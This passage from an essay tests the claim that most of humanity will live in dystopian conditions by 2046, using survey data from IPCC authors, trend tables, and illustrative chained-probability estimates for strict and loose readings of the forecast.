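These scientists were not unusual in expecting so much warming. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (Wynes, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 211 IPCC authors. Their median estimate was 2.7°C of warming by 2100, and the median chance they gave of reaching 3°C by then was 50 percent. Nature surveyed scientists who had written an IPCC report in 2021, and about four fifths of those who replied expected to see catastrophic impacts in their lifetimes. According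 to Scientific American, Paola Arias, one of the report's authors, decided not to have children because the future was so uncertain.

Wynes and colleagues also asked the scientists they surveyed what they thought their peers believed. Those who expected extreme warming tended to think their colleagues agreed with them, and so did those who expected very little. A scientist who says "most of us think" may therefore be wrong about the others, which is a good reason to use surveys.

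Even experts' own answers can conflict. The median author expected the world to reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2075, which in the IPCC's scenarios usually goes with less than 2°C of warming. Many of the authors specialize in physics, ecology or energy, and that expertise doesn't qualify them to predict whether Nigeria's government will survive.

### The strict reading by 2046

Read strictly, the forecast that most of the world will be dystopian by 2046 means that more than half of humanity, or over four and a half billion people, will be living in dystopian conditions. One of its three conditions is a large fall in life expectancy, assumed here to mean seven years, about four times the fall during the COVID-19 pandemic.

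| Measure | Latest level | Level needed in 2046 | Change needed each year | Recent change each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of humanity undernourished | 7.8% | Over 50% | +2 points | −0.3 points |
| Life expectancy | 73.3 years | About 66 years | −0.3 years | +0.3 years since 2000 |
| People in areas armed groups control or contest | 204 million | Over 4.5 billion | +205 million | +7.5 million |

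Hunger and life expectancy are improving, contrary to the claim. State breakdown is getting worse, as the claim predicts, but far too slowly to affect most of the world by the mid-2040s. Even if the number of people affected by it keeps growing by 4 percent a year, as it has since 2021, it will reach only about 470 million in 2046, or 5 percent of humanity.

A life expectancy of 66 would only return the world to its level in 2000, so the threshold is lenient. Reaching it would still require death rates to roughly double at every age, which as a rule of thumb takes about seven years off life expectancy. For half of humanity, that would mean roughly 30 million extra deaths a year, at least 15 times the present toll from weather disasters, heat and smoke.

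Anyone who suffers at least one of the three conditions meets the strict reading. The same people often suffer more than one, as in Sudan, and the three groups combined are still far less than half of humanity.

Present trends don't rule out a sudden break, so the next step is to split a possible catastrophe into the series of events that would lead to it. The probabilities below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. They apply to one route, in which repeated crop failures lead to hunger and state breakdown across most of the world.

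| Link | Overall chance | In a fragile world | In a sturdier world |
|---|---|---|---|
| World harvests fail badly several times within a few years | 10% | 40% | 6.7% |
| Exporters hoard food and aid falls far short | 30% | 90% | 23.3% |
| Hunger or state breakdown reaches more than half of humanity | 5% | 40% | 1.1% |
| The crisis lasts for years | 40% | 90% | 34.4% |
| It would not have happened without the warming | 50% | 50% | 50% |
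| All of these together | 0.03% if independent | 6.5% | 0.003% |

If the links are independent, the probabilities in the overall column can simply be multiplied:

0.10 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.0003, or 0.03 percent

But the links are not independent. A large war could cut fertiliser supplies, close shipping routes and use up aid budgets at the same time. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the world becomes fragile in this way and a 90 percent chance that it stays sturdier. The probabilities in the last two columns average out to those in the overall column, but the answer is very different:

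0.10 × 6.5% + 0.90 × 0.003% ≈ 0.65%

Correlation makes the catastrophe about twenty times more likely, even though the overall probability of each link is unchanged. Multiplying small probabilities as if the events were unrelated can therefore understate the risk. But however closely the links are connected, the whole chain can't be more likely than its least likely link, which here has a probability of 5 percent.

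The strict reading could also come true by other routes, such as a nuclear war that begins over water. Three separate routes with the same probability would bring the total to nearly 2 percent. Adding links can also make the result too low, because each new one shrinks the product even if it adds nothing to the argument. The remedy is to estimate each link's probability given that the earlier ones have happened.

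With these inputs, the strict reading has about a 1 percent chance, though the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. Even if the world were certain to become fragile, the route through failed harvests would have only a 6.5 percent chance. Someone who thinks the strict reading is more likely than not would need to explain which links are much stronger than the table assumes, especially the spread of hunger or state breakdown to more than half of humanity.

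Evidence within a few years could change the estimate. If hunger rose by a steady percentage each year to the level in the strict reading, about 12 percent of humanity would be undernourished in 2030, whereas the UN agencies expect about 6 percent. A rise to 12 percent would be a strong reason to take the strict reading more seriously, as would several years of falling life expectancy without a pandemic, or a doubling of the number of people living under armed groups. If none of these happens, conditions would have to deteriorate even faster in the remaining years for the claim to come true.

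### The loose reading by 2046

The loose reading has much lower thresholds, and some people already meet them. In a 2023 worldwide poll, about 30 percent of people said they had experienced a disaster in the previous five years, but frequent disasters are only one of the loose reading's conditions.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that by 2046 there is a 60 percent chance of frequent disasters for most people, 80 percent of clearly higher costs, 50 percent of displacement nearby and 60 percent of harsher politics. The loose reading also requires states and food supplies to keep functioning, so add a 97 percent chance of that. If all of these are independent, the result is:

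0.60 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.97 ≈ 14 percent

Disasters can raise prices, displace people and make politics harsher, so the true probability should be higher. With these inputs, it can't exceed 50 percent, the chance of displacement nearby. Climate change would also have to be the cause, and politics is the hardest part to attribute to it. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, estimated that 72 percent of the world's people already lived under autocracies in 2024, mostly for reasons that have little to do with climate.

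The probability depends on the definition. If any three of the four hardships are enough, the same independent probabilities give about 50 percent instead of 14. Two people could agree about every flood, food price and election of the next twenty years and still disagree about whether the forecast, read loosely, had come true.
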